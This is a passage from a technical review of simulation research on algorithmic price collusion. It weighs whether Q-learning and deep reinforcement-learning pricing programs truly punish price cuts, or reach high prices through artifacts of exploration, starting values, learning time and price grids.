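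Synchronous programs with memory and patience settled at a median of 6.25, far above the competitive price they reach when myopic. Calvano and colleagues count this as genuine collusion among better learners, but the evidence is mixed. Synchronous updating corrects a program's estimate of current profit at every price, but not the estimated value of states the program never visits. A program may therefore avoid a price cut because of a threat that exists only in starting values it never updated. When the researchers added random exploration, the synchronous median fell to 4.59, still well above competition, so some of the effect remained under a better test of those estimates.

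### Inflated starting values

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who ran the 2020 simulations, replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) that the problem lay in how the programs explored. Inflated starting values make a program work through its options mechanically, always taking the one that currently looks best. The programs in the 2020 simulations explored by choosing at random, and their starting values were neutral, based on a rival that acts at random.

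Their 2023 note compares the two methods. It uses a market like the one in the Asker papers, with a unit cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and a grid of 15 prices, and averages 1,000 runs for each setting. All the programs update asynchronously. With inflated starting values, memoryless programs again settled on prices well above cost. With random exploration, they almost always settled on the lowest price above cost, about 1.07, and never ended more than one step above it. On a grid of 100 prices, their prices fell almost to cost.

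The second control gave the same split. Programs with one period of memory and inflated starting values charged high prices even when the discount factor was close to zero. Randomly exploring programs priced competitively at low discount factors and raised their prices as the discount factor increased, until they earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. In the forced-deviation test, programs that had reached high prices through random exploration punished the deviation, but the high-priced programs in the controls did not.

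The same asynchronous updating rule gave competitive prices once the researchers changed the starting values and the exploration. This result counters the narrower claim that asynchronous updating by itself produces spurious collusion.

The note is less convincing about the patient programs. It gives only one pair of settings for random exploration, a learning rate of 0.3 and $\beta=4\times10^{-4}$. That $\beta$ makes exploration fade a hundred times faster than at the setting the 2020 paper studied most closely. A memoryless program still makes about 2,500 random choices, or 167 for each of its 15 prices, which is plenty. A program with memory has 3,375 entries to learn. If the researchers used the same settings for it, random choice reached each entry about 0.2 times on average, by the measure in their 2020 paper. In that paper, they considered four visits barely sufficient. The patient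 programs' high prices could then be partly due to poor learning as well as punishment.

### Random exploration that stops too soon

Asker and colleagues had also tried random exploration, and they were not impressed by it. They kept the inflated starting values and let their memoryless, myopic programs choose at random with a probability that declined over 10,000 periods. Then they switched random choice off and waited for prices to settle. The amount of exploration varied widely:

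| Chance of a random choice in period 10,000 | Fewest times a program tried any price | Median final price | Highest final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 14 | 8.03 | 10.00 |
| 1% | 17 | 7.68 | 10.00 |
| 10% | 24 | 6.27 | 10.00 |
| 40% | 48 | 4.15 | 10.00 |

Calvano and colleagues cite these results as support because more random exploration brought prices closer to the competitive level. Asker and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from them because the median price was still about twice the competitive price even after a great deal of costly exploration.

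Inflated starting values cannot explain the last row. At a learning rate of 0.1, a starting value keeps only $0.9^{48}$ of its weight, or about 0.6 percent, after 48 revisions. By the time exploration stopped, the lists were based almost entirely on experience. But that experience came from periods in which the rival was also choosing at random at least 40 percent of the time, so it is a poor guide to what a price earns against a rival whose behaviour has settled.

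### Lessons learned while everyone experiments

*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024), an extended abstract, describes a faithful replication of the 2020 market in which memoryless programs also reach supracompetitive prices. Lambin argues for a general explanation in which simultaneous experimentation and slow relearning produce both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and neither outcome causes the other.

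Each program first learns the value of its prices while its rival is also experimenting. Those values can differ greatly from what the same prices earn once both programs stop experimenting. When both reduce their experimenting at the same time, each program corrects the value of the price it is charging but leaves the other values unchanged. It may then never discover that a price cut would raise its profit.

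The baseline market's demand formula allows this to be worked out in a simplified case. Suppose two myopic, memoryless programs choose prices at random until the value each assigns to a price matches the average profit from that price, and then both stop exploring at the same time. Their values are identical, so they choose the same price in each period.

| Price | Average profit against a random rival | Profit when both firms charge this price |
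|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 0.308 | 0.236 |
| 1.54 | 0.313 | 0.252 |
| 1.58 | 0.314 | 0.266 |
| 1.62 | 0.312 | 0.280 |
| 1.66 | 0.308 | 0.293 |
| 1.70 | 0.300 | 0.304 |

Both programs start at 1.58, the price with the highest expected profit against a random rival. There they earn 0.266 instead of the 0.314 on their lists, so the profit listed for 1.58 falls until another price has a higher one. The same thing happens at 1.54, 1.62, 1.51 and 1.66. At 1.70 the programs earn slightly more than their lists predicted, and they stay. Their profit gain is about 0.70, although neither can remember past prices or take future profit into account.

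Both firms are making a mistake, because either one would earn 0.321, about 6 percent more than it does now, if it charged 1.58 while its rival charged 1.70. But the value of 1.58 in its program's list is 0.300 or less, because the program last charged that price when its rival was charging it too.

Similar results appear with other kinds of learner. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that post independent random prices, fit a demand curve that ignores their competitors, and then charge the price that is optimal under that curve. It proves that these firms end up charging more than the competitive price if their early prices were similar enough. Banchio and Mantegazza prove a related result for Q-learning programs in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side gains by defecting.

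The trap in the simplified case is easy to escape, though. If one program tries 1.58 again while the other stays at 1.70, the value it assigns to 1.58 starts to rise. At a learning rate of 0.15, two or three such tries are enough to make the program switch. Lambin's mechanism therefore works only if exploration ends before either program has made many such tries against a rival that stays put.

### Whether the results really conflict

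The number of those experiments explains much of the disagreement between Asker and Calvano. If a rival counts as steady once it chooses at random in no more than one period in ten, a memoryless program in the 2023 note still has about 250 random choices to make, or 17 for each price. In the runs by Asker and colleagues, a program had at most about five random choices left for each of the 100 prices, and none in the most exploratory runs. The two groups used similar markets, so the market does not explain why their controls came out differently. The learning rates of 0.1 and 0.3 may have contributed, since a higher rate corrects a mistaken value in fewer tries.

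The conflict between Lambin and the 2020 paper is harder to resolve. Both study the same market, and Lambin presents the replication as faithful, so no obvious difference in design explains the conflict. Part of it may come from wording. The 2020 paper reports a memoryless profit gain slightly above the 12 percent that rounding produces, while Lambin's abstract describes the memoryless prices only as supracompetitive, which could mean a gain of 15 percent or 70 percent. Memoryless programs could explain the 2020 results without punishment only if they earned most of the 85 percent gain at the same learning rate, exploration schedule and discount factor. A gain of 15 percent would instead support the original interpretation.

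The discount factor matters even when agents cannot collude. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) study Q-learning programs without memory in markets where the cheaper firm makes every sale. They prove that if the programs keep exploring at a small constant rate, in the long run they charge the competitive price almost all the time. Their simulations are consistent with this, but the time it takes grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises, so a simulation of ordinary length can stop while prices are still high.

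Patience slows memoryless learning because it makes the gain from undercutting small relative to the values the programs compare. In the baseline market, when two myopic programs price at 1.70, the extra 0.017 from undercutting is nearly 6 percent of the value they assign to their current price. At a discount factor of 0.95, that value includes all future profit and is about 6.08, so the same 0.017 is less than 0.3 percent of it. A slightly outdated estimate is then enough to hide the gain. Xu and Zhao add that trying an unprofitable price can raise its estimated value, because every update adds the discounted value of the best available price, so exploration keeps introducing new errors as experience removes old ones.

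This weakens one of the main arguments for genuine collusion. Calvano and colleagues interpret prices rising with the discount factor as a sign of punishment. If memoryless programs also take far longer to reach competitive prices when the discount factor is high, some of that rise would appear in any finite simulation, with or without punishment. A fairer control would remove memory, keep the discount factor high, and run long enough to show whether prices are still falling.

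Researchers disagree about which kind of exploration protects against spurious collusion. *Learned Collusion* (2023) treats memoryless learning as ineffective at supporting collusion when experimentation fades away, and cites Banchio and Mantegazza for the finding that cooperation occurs when experimentation continues. Xu and Zhao conclude nearly the opposite about the long run: fading exploration can leave programs stuck at a high price, and continuing exploration eventually frees them. A review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), reports that Q-learning programs with enough random exploration show no collusion in price competition. These results cover different games, learning rates and lengths of time, so "enough exploration" is meaningful only when a researcher specifies all three.

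### Battery storage and smarter rivals

Poor exploration can also make programs appear to collude outside simple pricing games. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a few programs that buy and sell a storable good, using batteries in an electricity market as the example. A battery owner profits by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. The more competing owners do this, the smaller the price difference becomes, so they earn more as a group if each trades less.

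The programs received only past market prices and their own payoffs. They were instructed only to maximise profit and could not communicate, yet they quickly learned to make decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication. They also found that a regulator might restore good outcomes by requiring the programs to learn separately or by intervening while they learn. A regulator who attributed the decisions to deliberate punishment would have little reason to examine the training process.

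If seeming collusion is a mistake, a better algorithm should be able to profit from it. *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, reports simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms do exploit the seemingly collusive ones, and suggests that better algorithms may sometimes reduce the problem. Calvano and colleagues had claimed in 2020 that even the smartest opponent could exploit their trained programs very little, because the average loss from imperfect replies was only 0.2 percent.

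Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute that claim in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 market, froze them, and computed the most profitable long-run plan against each one. A single price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, much as before. But the best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and both programs were already playing a best reply in only one pair.

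Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the 0.2 percent figure as the loss from a single wrong choice, after which the program returns to its usual strategy. The two figures are then compatible, because a rival may profit from a series of cuts even when a single cut is unprofitable. Differences in training explain part of the gap. Most of their programs trained for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts. Retraining five pairs under the original stopping rule reduced the average gain from the best plan to 10.4 percent. In those pairs, the learned punishments made a single cut unprofitable, but a rival that planned further ahead could still exploit the programs.

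## Experiments that change the learning time and the price grid

Calvano and colleagues let their programs train for as long as they needed and gave them 15 prices to choose from. Critics question both choices. Collusion may take longer to learn than any firm would wait, which would make the simulations a poor guide to real markets. The high prices may also depend on the coarse grid and disappear when firms can charge any price.

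### How long a firm would have to wait

In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, a session took about 850,000 periods to settle. That is about 97 years if firms change prices once an hour, 1.6 years if they change them once a minute, and 10 days if they change them once a second.

The discount factor of 0.95 makes the wait look worse, because it values profit 100 periods away at only 0.6 percent of profit today. Den Boer and colleagues express the problem as an effective horizon, the point after which all later profit adds less than 0.1 percent to the total, whatever prices the firms charge. The lowest and highest profits a firm can earn in one period of the baseline market are 0.0911 and 0.4270, so the horizon is

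$$T=\frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{0.0911}{1000\times 0.4270}\right)}{\ln 0.95}\approx 165\text{ periods}.$$

Even the quickest sessions took about 400,000 periods, more than 2,400 times as long. Den Boer and colleagues therefore conclude, in the journal version of their paper, that the programs learn to collude too late for it to matter to the profit the firm wants to maximise.

During the first 165 periods, even when exploration fades fastest, each program follows its learned table less than once on average and otherwise chooses at random, so its profit depends on the grid. Thirteen of the 15 prices lie above the competitive price, so two firms choosing at random charge 1.70 on average and earn 0.280 each, a profit gain of 0.50. On a grid centred on the competitive price, random choice would earn them only 0.164 each, about 26 percent less than under competition. When profits are discounted as the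 firms discount them, the extra profit therefore comes almost entirely from the range of prices the experimenter allowed rather than from learning.

The argument is sound within the model, but it assumes that the firm discounts the future exactly as its program does, which Q-learning does not require. A firm that discounts at 5 percent a year values profit 97 years away at less than 1 percent of its face value, so it too would have little reason to wait for a program that learns from hourly prices. If prices change every minute, the same learning takes 1.6 years, and the firm values profit that far away at 92 percent of its face value. It could therefore run a program with a discount factor of 0.95 per minute and still care a great deal about what the program earns after it has learned. The objection is strong for hourly prices but much weaker for prices that change every minute or second.

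Giving the program the firm's own patience does not solve the problem. Frick calculates that a discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour, which looks patient, amounts to a yearly factor of about $10^{-77}$. A factor of about 0.99998 would stretch the effective horizon past 400,000 periods, but it would also slow the learning. When a program repeats one price in the same state at a learning rate of 0.15, it needs about 92 revisions to halve an error in its estimate at a discount factor of 0.95, and about 231,000 at 0.99998.

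In the two-price market of den Boer and colleagues, the share of runs that ended in collusive equilibria fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1, even when exploration faded more slowly. In the 15-price market, the profit gain also fell but stayed between 70 and 90 percent. Den Boer and colleagues attribute this remaining gain to the grid's high range of prices, and the gain fell more steeply on a grid centred on the competitive price. Klein also found that performance collapsed when the discount factor was too close to 1.

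### Why exploration delays collusion

The two-price market also shows why the learning takes so long. Its most common collusive strategy is win-stay-lose-shift, in which a firm charges the low price only after the two prices have differed. Suppose the rival follows this strategy but chooses at random with probability $\varepsilon$, picking each price half the time. Undercutting then brings an expected immediate gain of

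$$G=\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)0.030+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,0.105.$$

The second term covers periods in which the rival happens to charge the low price, when a firm that has kept its own price high does especially badly. A period of punishment costs the firm

$$L=\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)0.115-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,0.250.$$

Undercutting raises the chance of punishment by only $1-\varepsilon$, because the rival sometimes sets a low price at random. That price can start a price war when the firm has not undercut, and it can prevent one when the firm has, because the two prices then match. At a discount factor of 0.95, the strategy can therefore be an equilibrium only if $0.95(1-\varepsilon)L\ge G$.

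| Rival's chance of a random choice | Gain from undercutting | Discounted expected punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.030 | 0.109 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.082 |
| 29.2% | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 50% | 0.049 | 0.011 |

Win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium only once exploration falls below 29.2 percent. For permanent punishment, den Boer and colleagues put the limit at 51.5 percent. When exploration fades at $\beta=10^{-4}$, it falls below the first limit after 12,308 periods and the second after 6,633. In the simulations, almost no pair of programs adopted win-stay-lose-shift before period 12,308, and the share of pairs using it then grew until about period 40,000.

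By the time the equilibrium exists, most programs have learned to charge the low price, so they reach the high price together only if both try it at random in the same period. The chance of this is $\varepsilon^2/4$, or about 1 in 47 at period 12,308 and 1 in 12,000 at period 40,000. Both programs must also learn to prefer the high price at about the same time. A program that switches alone earns 0.118 while its rival earns 0.368, and it soon lowers its estimate of the high price's value again.

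Faster fading brings the equilibrium forward but leaves the programs fewer chances to find it. Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at each of five speeds:

| $\beta$ | Period at which win-stay-lose-shift becomes possible | Runs ending in either punishing equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 123,086 | 54% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 12,309 | 46% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,231 | 16% |
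| $10^{-2}$ | 123 | 1% |

Only the last speed makes the equilibrium possible within 165 periods, and at that speed collusion almost vanishes. When exploration started at 29.2 percent, learning remained slow, and the share of runs reaching win-stay-lose-shift fell from 41 to about 36 percent. A firm could not choose that starting point without already knowing the market's profits. Holding exploration at 10 percent produced much less collusion.

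Den Boer and colleagues call the slowness an intrinsic property of the algorithm. The evidence supports this for Q-learning with this kind of exploration, but it does not show what other algorithms can do.

### Training in advance and shorter periods

Calvano and colleagues anticipated the complaint about speed and suggested, among other things, that firms could train programs in a simulation before using them. Klein points out that developers already train programs for board games and self-driving cars this way. Den Boer and colleagues reply that a developer knows the rules of a board game, but a firm can learn its customers' demand only by selling to them. Programs trained in a simulation that gets demand wrong may learn the wrong prices. This objection does not rule out advance training, but the result would depend on how closely the simulation resembles the market.

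Firms could also use very short periods. At one price a second, even Q-learning would finish in 10 days. But Frick notes that a period must last long enough for customers to respond to the new price and for the firm to observe its profit. The simulated firms see the exact profit from each pair of prices, without random variation. A real shop that changed its price every second would make no sale in most periods, so it would need many more periods to tell a good price from a bad one.

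Short periods also make it harder for two firms to keep their price changes synchronized. The simulations in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) suggest that random variation in when firms change their prices can reduce collusion. Collusion was also more likely in the simulations when a program could detect its rival's latest price and react to it. To collude, firms that reprice every second would therefore need fast and reliable information about each other's prices, as well as enough sales to learn from.

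### Faster algorithms

The most direct way to shorten the learning time is to use a better learning algorithm. Deep Q-learning replaces the table used in ordinary Q-learning with a neural network, so each experience changes the estimated values of many prices and states at once. Frick credits Matthias Hettich with showing in 2021 that deep Q-learning settles faster than ordinary Q-learning in the 2020 market, though still too slowly for commercial use.

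Higher speed did not bring punishment in the experiments of Han (2021), in *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*. Han's programs stored recent periods in a memory and trained on 128 of them at a time, and the choice of which periods to train on had a large effect on the result:

- Programs that drew at random from the last 2,000 periods mostly charged 1.47 or 1.51 after a million periods, close to the competitive price.
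- Programs that used only the latest 128 periods settled slightly higher.
- Programs that kept only the periods in which they had earned no more than their rival settled at 1.79 after about 375,000 periods.

Han compares the last figure with the 850,000 periods of the 2020 study and concludes that attention to relative performance helps firms coordinate. A simpler explanation is that the program forgets every successful price cut, so it cannot learn from them that undercutting pays. At every price on this grid, the firm with the lower price earns more, and the program forgets the periods in which it earned more than its rival.

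Han's forced-deviation test supports this reading, because the rival did not react to the price cut. After training, the networks chose the same price whatever the firms had charged before, so they could not punish a cut. Programs that ignore past prices behave like memoryless agents, for which competition is the only equilibrium. The low prices in the random-memory result are therefore limited evidence for Han's interpretation that random sampling had broken up collusion.

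### Frick's actor-critic programs

Frick tested a more modern algorithm, soft actor-critic, in the 2020 market. It trains two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the two prices from the previous period. The actor uses those two prices to set the mean and spread of a distribution, and the program draws its next price from that distribution. The program can charge any price between about 1.43 and 1.97, rather than only those on a grid.

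Several features speed up learning. When the program tries a price, it also updates its estimates for nearby prices. It stores up to 100,000 past periods and trains on a random 128 of them every period. It must keep a certain amount of randomness overall, but it learns to price more predictably where the best choice is clear and experiment more elsewhere. It maximises average profit without discounting, so there is no need to choose a discount factor for very short periods.

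Frick ran 100 simulations with different random seeds. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. After 50,000 periods, the profit gain averaged about 30 percent and ranged from 10 to 60 percent. Choosing at random from the original 15 prices would produce a profit gain of 50 percent, so these profits alone are not evidence of coordination.

To look for punishment, Frick switched off learning and randomness and made each program in turn undercut its rival for one period. Only 36 percent of these cuts were unprofitable (95 percent confidence interval, 30 to 43 percent). Each simulation included two cuts, one by each program, so the share of simulations in which neither program could gain by undercutting is at most 36 percent.

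Frick found that the rival retaliated in every case where the cut lost money. The rival typically lowered its price for one period, and then the two programs raised their prices again in small steps, matching each other. In one simulation that Frick examined closely, the programs returned to the high price after small departures from it but settled near the competitive price after large ones. Of the cuts that lost money when made once, 83 percent still lost money when the program repeated them for five periods.

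The 36 percent figure does not show that punishment spread during training. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, 41 percent of price cuts were unprofitable. A firm that undercuts the competitive price loses money even if its rival does not react, so an unprofitable cut is evidence of punishment only when prices are clearly above the competitive level.

The profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, but that figure is one period's gain spread over 100 periods. By the demand formula, two firms with a profit gain of 30 percent each charge about 1.56. If one undercuts and the other does not react, the undercutting firm's profit rises by about 0.9 percent in that period, or 0.009 percent over 100 periods. At a profit gain of 50 percent, the increase over 100 periods is about 0.025 percent. A single cut would earn this little even if it went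 unpunished, and a firm that undercut an unresponsive rival in every period could collect the full gain each time.

Frick found that proximal policy optimisation, which learns from its current behaviour instead of a long memory of past periods, was faster still. It reached profit gains above 80 percent in around 5,000 periods, or about seven months of hourly prices. But the programs charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so a rival could have undercut them without retaliation. Frick attributes this to the fact that such algorithms generally perform poorly in situations they have rarely encountered.

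The same algorithm can learn to retaliate in a different market. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) applied it to firms that sell a limited stock over a fixed season. When the researchers forced one of the two pricing programs to deviate, both responded competitively and then quickly returned to high prices.

In the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, the results so far are:

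| Learner | Periods | Time at one price an hour | Profit gain | Response to a price cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 2020 study | about 850,000 | 97 years | 70–90% | More than 95% of cuts unprofitable at the setting studied most closely |
| Deep Q-learning that forgets its successes (Han) | about 375,000 | 43 years | almost 90% | None |
| Soft actor-critic (Frick) | about 50,000 | 6 years | about 30% | 36% of cuts unprofitable |
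| Proximal policy optimisation (Frick) | about 5,000 | 7 months | above 80% | None |

Frick's results disprove the strongest versions of both criticisms, that punishment requires very slow learning and that it requires discrete prices. Some pairs of programs learned to punish price cuts within 50,000 periods and without a price grid. Slow learning and discrete prices could still help explain why profits were so high in the 2020 study. Frick changed the algorithm, the set of prices and the treatment of future profit together, so the drop in average profit gain from about 85 to 30 percent can't be attributed to any one of them. The two faster learners that matched the 2020 study's profits did so without any punishment, so high profits alone are especially weak evidence of collusion when the algorithm learns fast.

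### What rounding contributes

The 12 percent that rounding can add to a profit gain comes from the gap between the competitive price of 1.473 and the nearest grid prices, 1.466 and 1.505. If both firms charge 1.505, each earns 0.2363, and the profit gain is

$$\frac{0.2363-0.2229}{0.3375-0.2229}\approx 0.12.$$

Neither firm is colluding or making a mistake, because a firm that cut its price to 1.466 alone would earn 0.2362, slightly less than before. If both firms charge 1.466, neither gains by raising its price alone, and the profit gain is about −2 percent. Competition on this grid can therefore produce a profit gain of either −2 or 12 percent. Han's random-memory programs most often chose the two prices that produce these results, so their prices were about as competitive as the grid allows.

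Rounding accounts for only a small part of an 85 percent profit gain. It matters more in control experiments, where a gain of 15 percent might otherwise be mistaken for slight collusion. With a finer grid of 100 prices over the same range, rounding up would add at most about 2 percent.

Rounding also explains why prices set by the memoryless programs in the 2023 note by Calvano and colleagues stopped one step above cost when the grid had 15 prices but fell almost to cost when it had 100. A firm that undercuts another in that market takes every customer but gives up at least one step of margin. With 15 prices, the lowest price above cost earns each firm about 7 percent of its monopoly profit, and the next price down is below cost, so undercutting would lose money. With 100 prices, a firm can undercut while giving up very little margin.

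### Finer grids for programs with memory

A finer grid is a fair test for memoryless programs because their list of values grows only in proportion to the number of prices. For a program that remembers both firms' last prices, the table grows with the cube of that number. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the training time at two million periods and trained 1,024 pairs of programs on each of several grids over the same price range:

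| Number of prices | Table entries | Average visits to each entry | Average collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had predicted this decline. As exploration fades, the programs keep returning to a few price pairs, and most of the table retains its starting values or reflects a few early experiences. A finer grid spreads the same experience over more entries, which should weaken coordination.

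The experiment therefore changes two things at once. With 200 prices, a program cannot visit even a third of its table, so the result does not show whether collusion would survive on a fine grid with enough training. The remaining high prices do not show that some collusion survived, either. In the 2020 design, the starting values favour a price of about 1.58, which is already above the competitive level, so a program that had learned nothing about its rival's reactions would also charge more than the competitive price.

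High prices can also persist for other reasons, whichever price grid is used. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) studies Q-learning firms that stop experimenting at some point, with any number of firms and any finite list of prices. It establishes conditions under which the firms get stuck at prices above the competitive level, and a minimum probability that this happens. A finer grid may make this outcome rarer, but it is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

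### Price cycles in Klein's market

In Klein's turn-taking market, a finer grid changed the pattern of prices as well as their level. With seven prices from 0 to 1, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium with a fixed price, and 241 of these held the monopoly price of 0.5. With 25 prices, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Most of the time, the firms undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price and the undercutting began again.

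The size of the steps helps explain the change. The firm with the lower price earns the whole market profit of $p(1-p)$. With seven prices, the smallest cut from the monopoly price of 0.5 lowers that profit from 0.250 to 0.222, and three such cuts bring the price to zero. With 25 prices, the smallest cut lowers the profit only to 0.248, and it takes twelve cuts to reach zero. A rival that answers a small cut with another small cut then does little damage, because the two firms take turns serving the whole market at nearly the monopoly price.

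The programs with 25 prices also had less experience to learn from per table entry. Over 500,000 periods, Klein's exploration schedule gives each program about 18,000 random choices, or roughly 370 per entry in the seven-price table but only 29 per entry in the 25-price table. Klein's comparison therefore does not separate the effect of smaller price steps from the effect of fewer random choices per entry.

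The cycles are profitable but do not meet Klein's standard for collusion, because one of the two programs was not playing a best reply. In each run, that program made every costly jump back to a high price. Its rival was playing a best reply and earned about as much as it would at the monopoly price, sometimes more.

A finer grid also raises the profit that counts as competitive. Klein's benchmark is a cycle in which the firms share the burden of raising the price. With seven prices, the lowest price in the market falls from 3/6 to 2/6, 1/6 and then 0, where it stays for one more period while a firm raises its price again. Each firm earns 49 percent of its monopoly profit in this cycle. The same calculation for 25 prices gives about 61 percent. Average profits stayed above the benchmark on every grid Klein tried, but on the finer grids the firms would have earned much of that profit through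 ordinary undercutting.

Frick's preliminary results suggest that fine price choices need not lead to cycles like these. When soft actor-critic programs took turns and could charge any price, they earned higher profit gains and played best replies to each other more often than when they moved simultaneously. If fuller tests confirm this, the loss of equilibria on Klein's finer grids would be due more to table-based Q-learning than to turn-taking markets.

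## Experiments that change the rivals and the market

Most of the simulations described so far train two identical programs together in one simple market, then test them against each other in the same market. Firms in real markets face changing demand, unequal costs and rivals with different software. Researchers have varied these conditions in simulations, usually one at a time. Changes to the market tend to weaken collusion. Giving trained programs an unfamiliar rival eliminates most or all of it, at least until they learn to play against that rival.

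### More firms and unequal firms

Calvano and colleagues repeated their 2020 simulations with three and four firms. The average profit gain fell from 85 percent with two firms to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

Economists expect collusion to become harder as the number of firms grows, because each firm's share of the collusive profit shrinks and undercutting becomes more tempting. Temptation can't explain this fall, though. Repeating the earlier calculation for permanent punishment gives the lowest discount factor at which a firm would keep to the monopoly price. It rises with the number of firms but stays far below the 0.95 in the simulations:

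| Firms | Profit gain | Lowest discount factor that sustains the monopoly price | Entries in each program's table | Average random visits to each entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 0.39 | 3,375 | 20 |
| 3 | 64% | 0.49 | 50,625 | 1 |
| 4 | 56% | 0.56 | 759,375 | 0.05 |

A better explanation is that the programs learned less. Each extra firm makes the table 15 times larger, but the researchers left the exploration schedule unchanged, so with four firms random choice never reached most entries. When the researchers gave the programs in the three-firm market more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose to nearly 75 percent and the programs played best replies to one another more often. This suggests that the high prices did not come from a failure to learn, since better training should then have lowered them.

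Gains of 56 or 64 percent would not be convincing on their own, because the gain would be about 70 percent if every firm charged the middle price on its grid, whether there were two, three or four firms. The better evidence is that the programs still punished a forced price cut, and that their punishments lasted longer and were generally harsher than with two firms.

Collusion weakened most when one firm entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The profit gain fell below 60 percent. The programs played best replies on the path of play in fewer than 10 percent of sessions, compared with about half in the baseline. Punishments were mild, and cutting the price was profitable in a sizable share of cases. Calvano and colleagues describe their main finding as robust to changes in the number of players and to various forms of uncertainty. Prices did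 stay high in this test, but much of the evidence that punishment supported them was missing.

Unequal costs reduced the gain less. When one firm's unit cost was 0.5 and the other's was 1, the gain was 76 percent, and when the first firm's cost was 0.25, it was 71 percent. The two firms would earn the most together if the lower-cost firm served more of the market, but the higher-cost firm would then lose profit, and the programs have no way to compensate each other. They converged instead on prices that gave the higher-cost firm a disproportionate share of the gain. This lowered the total, so part of the decline does not reflect weaker coordination.

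### Random demand and costs

In another variation, the 2020 study made demand random by changing how attractive it was to buy nothing. The programs set their prices without knowing whether demand would be high, normal or low that period. The profit gain fell from 85 to 80 percent with moderate shocks, which would move each firm's share of buyers at the monopoly price between about 30 and 42 percent. It fell to 70 percent with larger shocks, which would move that share between 25 and 44 percent.

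This was a fairly mild test. Random demand threatens collusion most when a firm cannot see its rival's price, because poor sales could then come from weak demand or from a secret price cut. The 2020 programs always received the rival's last price, so the shocks made their profits noisier but never hid a cut. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) reports that Calvano and colleagues later studied a market in which Q-learning programs could not observe their rivals' prices. The programs still colluded, using strategies much like those in the standard theory, in which an unexpectedly low market price sets off a temporary price war.

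Ye's own simulations tested a different threat, in which firms know whether demand is high or low before they set their prices. Two firms sell identical products that cost nothing to make, and high and low demand are equally likely. High demand makes undercutting more attractive. If both firms charge 2.66, a firm that cuts its price by one step of 0.5 gains about 7.2 when demand is high and about 3.9 when it is low.

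At a discount factor of 0.96, the two programs most often charged one constant price through booms and slumps. They did so in 49 percent of sessions, at an average price of 2.66, and earned 81 percent of monopoly profit. When demand never changed, they usually earned 85 percent. In theory, competing firms earn no profit in this market, so both percentages are also profit gains, although two firms charging the lowest price above cost would score 22 percent.

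The smallest possible price cut was profitable 17 percent of the time in slumps and 31 percent in booms. Retaliation therefore deterred most cuts, but less reliably than in the 2020 market, where fewer than 5 percent of cuts were profitable. Ye attributes most of this difference to the products being identical, which lets a firm that undercuts its rivals capture every customer.

Programs with discount factors between about 0.70 and 0.85 usually charged prices close to the competitive level in booms and higher prices in slumps. Economic theory predicts this pattern when firms are not patient enough to resist undercutting in a boom. Lower prices in booms are therefore not a reliable sign of competition.

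This pattern broke down when only one program could observe the state of demand. The uninformed program treated its rival's low prices during booms as attempts to undercut it, and the resulting price wars kept prices low in both booms and slumps. Unequal information therefore disrupted pricing more than the demand shocks did.

There is less evidence on changing costs. Ye cites a study by Ballestero in which programs that take turns setting prices still collude when their costs vary at random.

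### Unequal learning settings

In all of these variations, the competing programs learned in the same way. In a 2019 working-paper version of their study, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues changed only one program's settings. The baseline, with a learning rate of 0.05 and $\beta=8\times10^{-6}$, had a profit gain of 80 percent.

| Change | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One program's learning rate halved | 75% |
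| One program's learning rate doubled | 80% |
| One program's exploration fades half as fast | about 80% |
| One program's exploration fades twice as fast | 78% |
| A third firm enters after the other two have trained | 74% |

The new entrant had to experiment, while the two established programs only kept updating their tables. It still earned about as much as they did, and the overall gain was the same as when three firms learned together from the start. The researchers concluded that diversity among algorithms does not affect collusion much, but they called these results highly preliminary, and no setting differed between the programs by more than a factor of two.

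Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in the same kind of market. They fixed how quickly one program's exploration faded and varied the other's. The program that explored for longer earned more, which they say is because it could keep learning after its rival had settled into a fixed pattern. They conclude that algorithmic collusion depends heavily on the two programs having the same settings.

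The studies conflict even on which program benefits. In the 2019 simulations, the program that explored less did slightly better. One possible reason is that a rival still revises the value of every price it charges after its exploration has faded, which would limit how long another program could take advantage of it. The 2019 result for the late entrant fits this explanation, but neither study tests it directly. Unequal settings clearly change how the firms divide the profit, but whether they also end collusion is unsettled.

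### Contests with other algorithms
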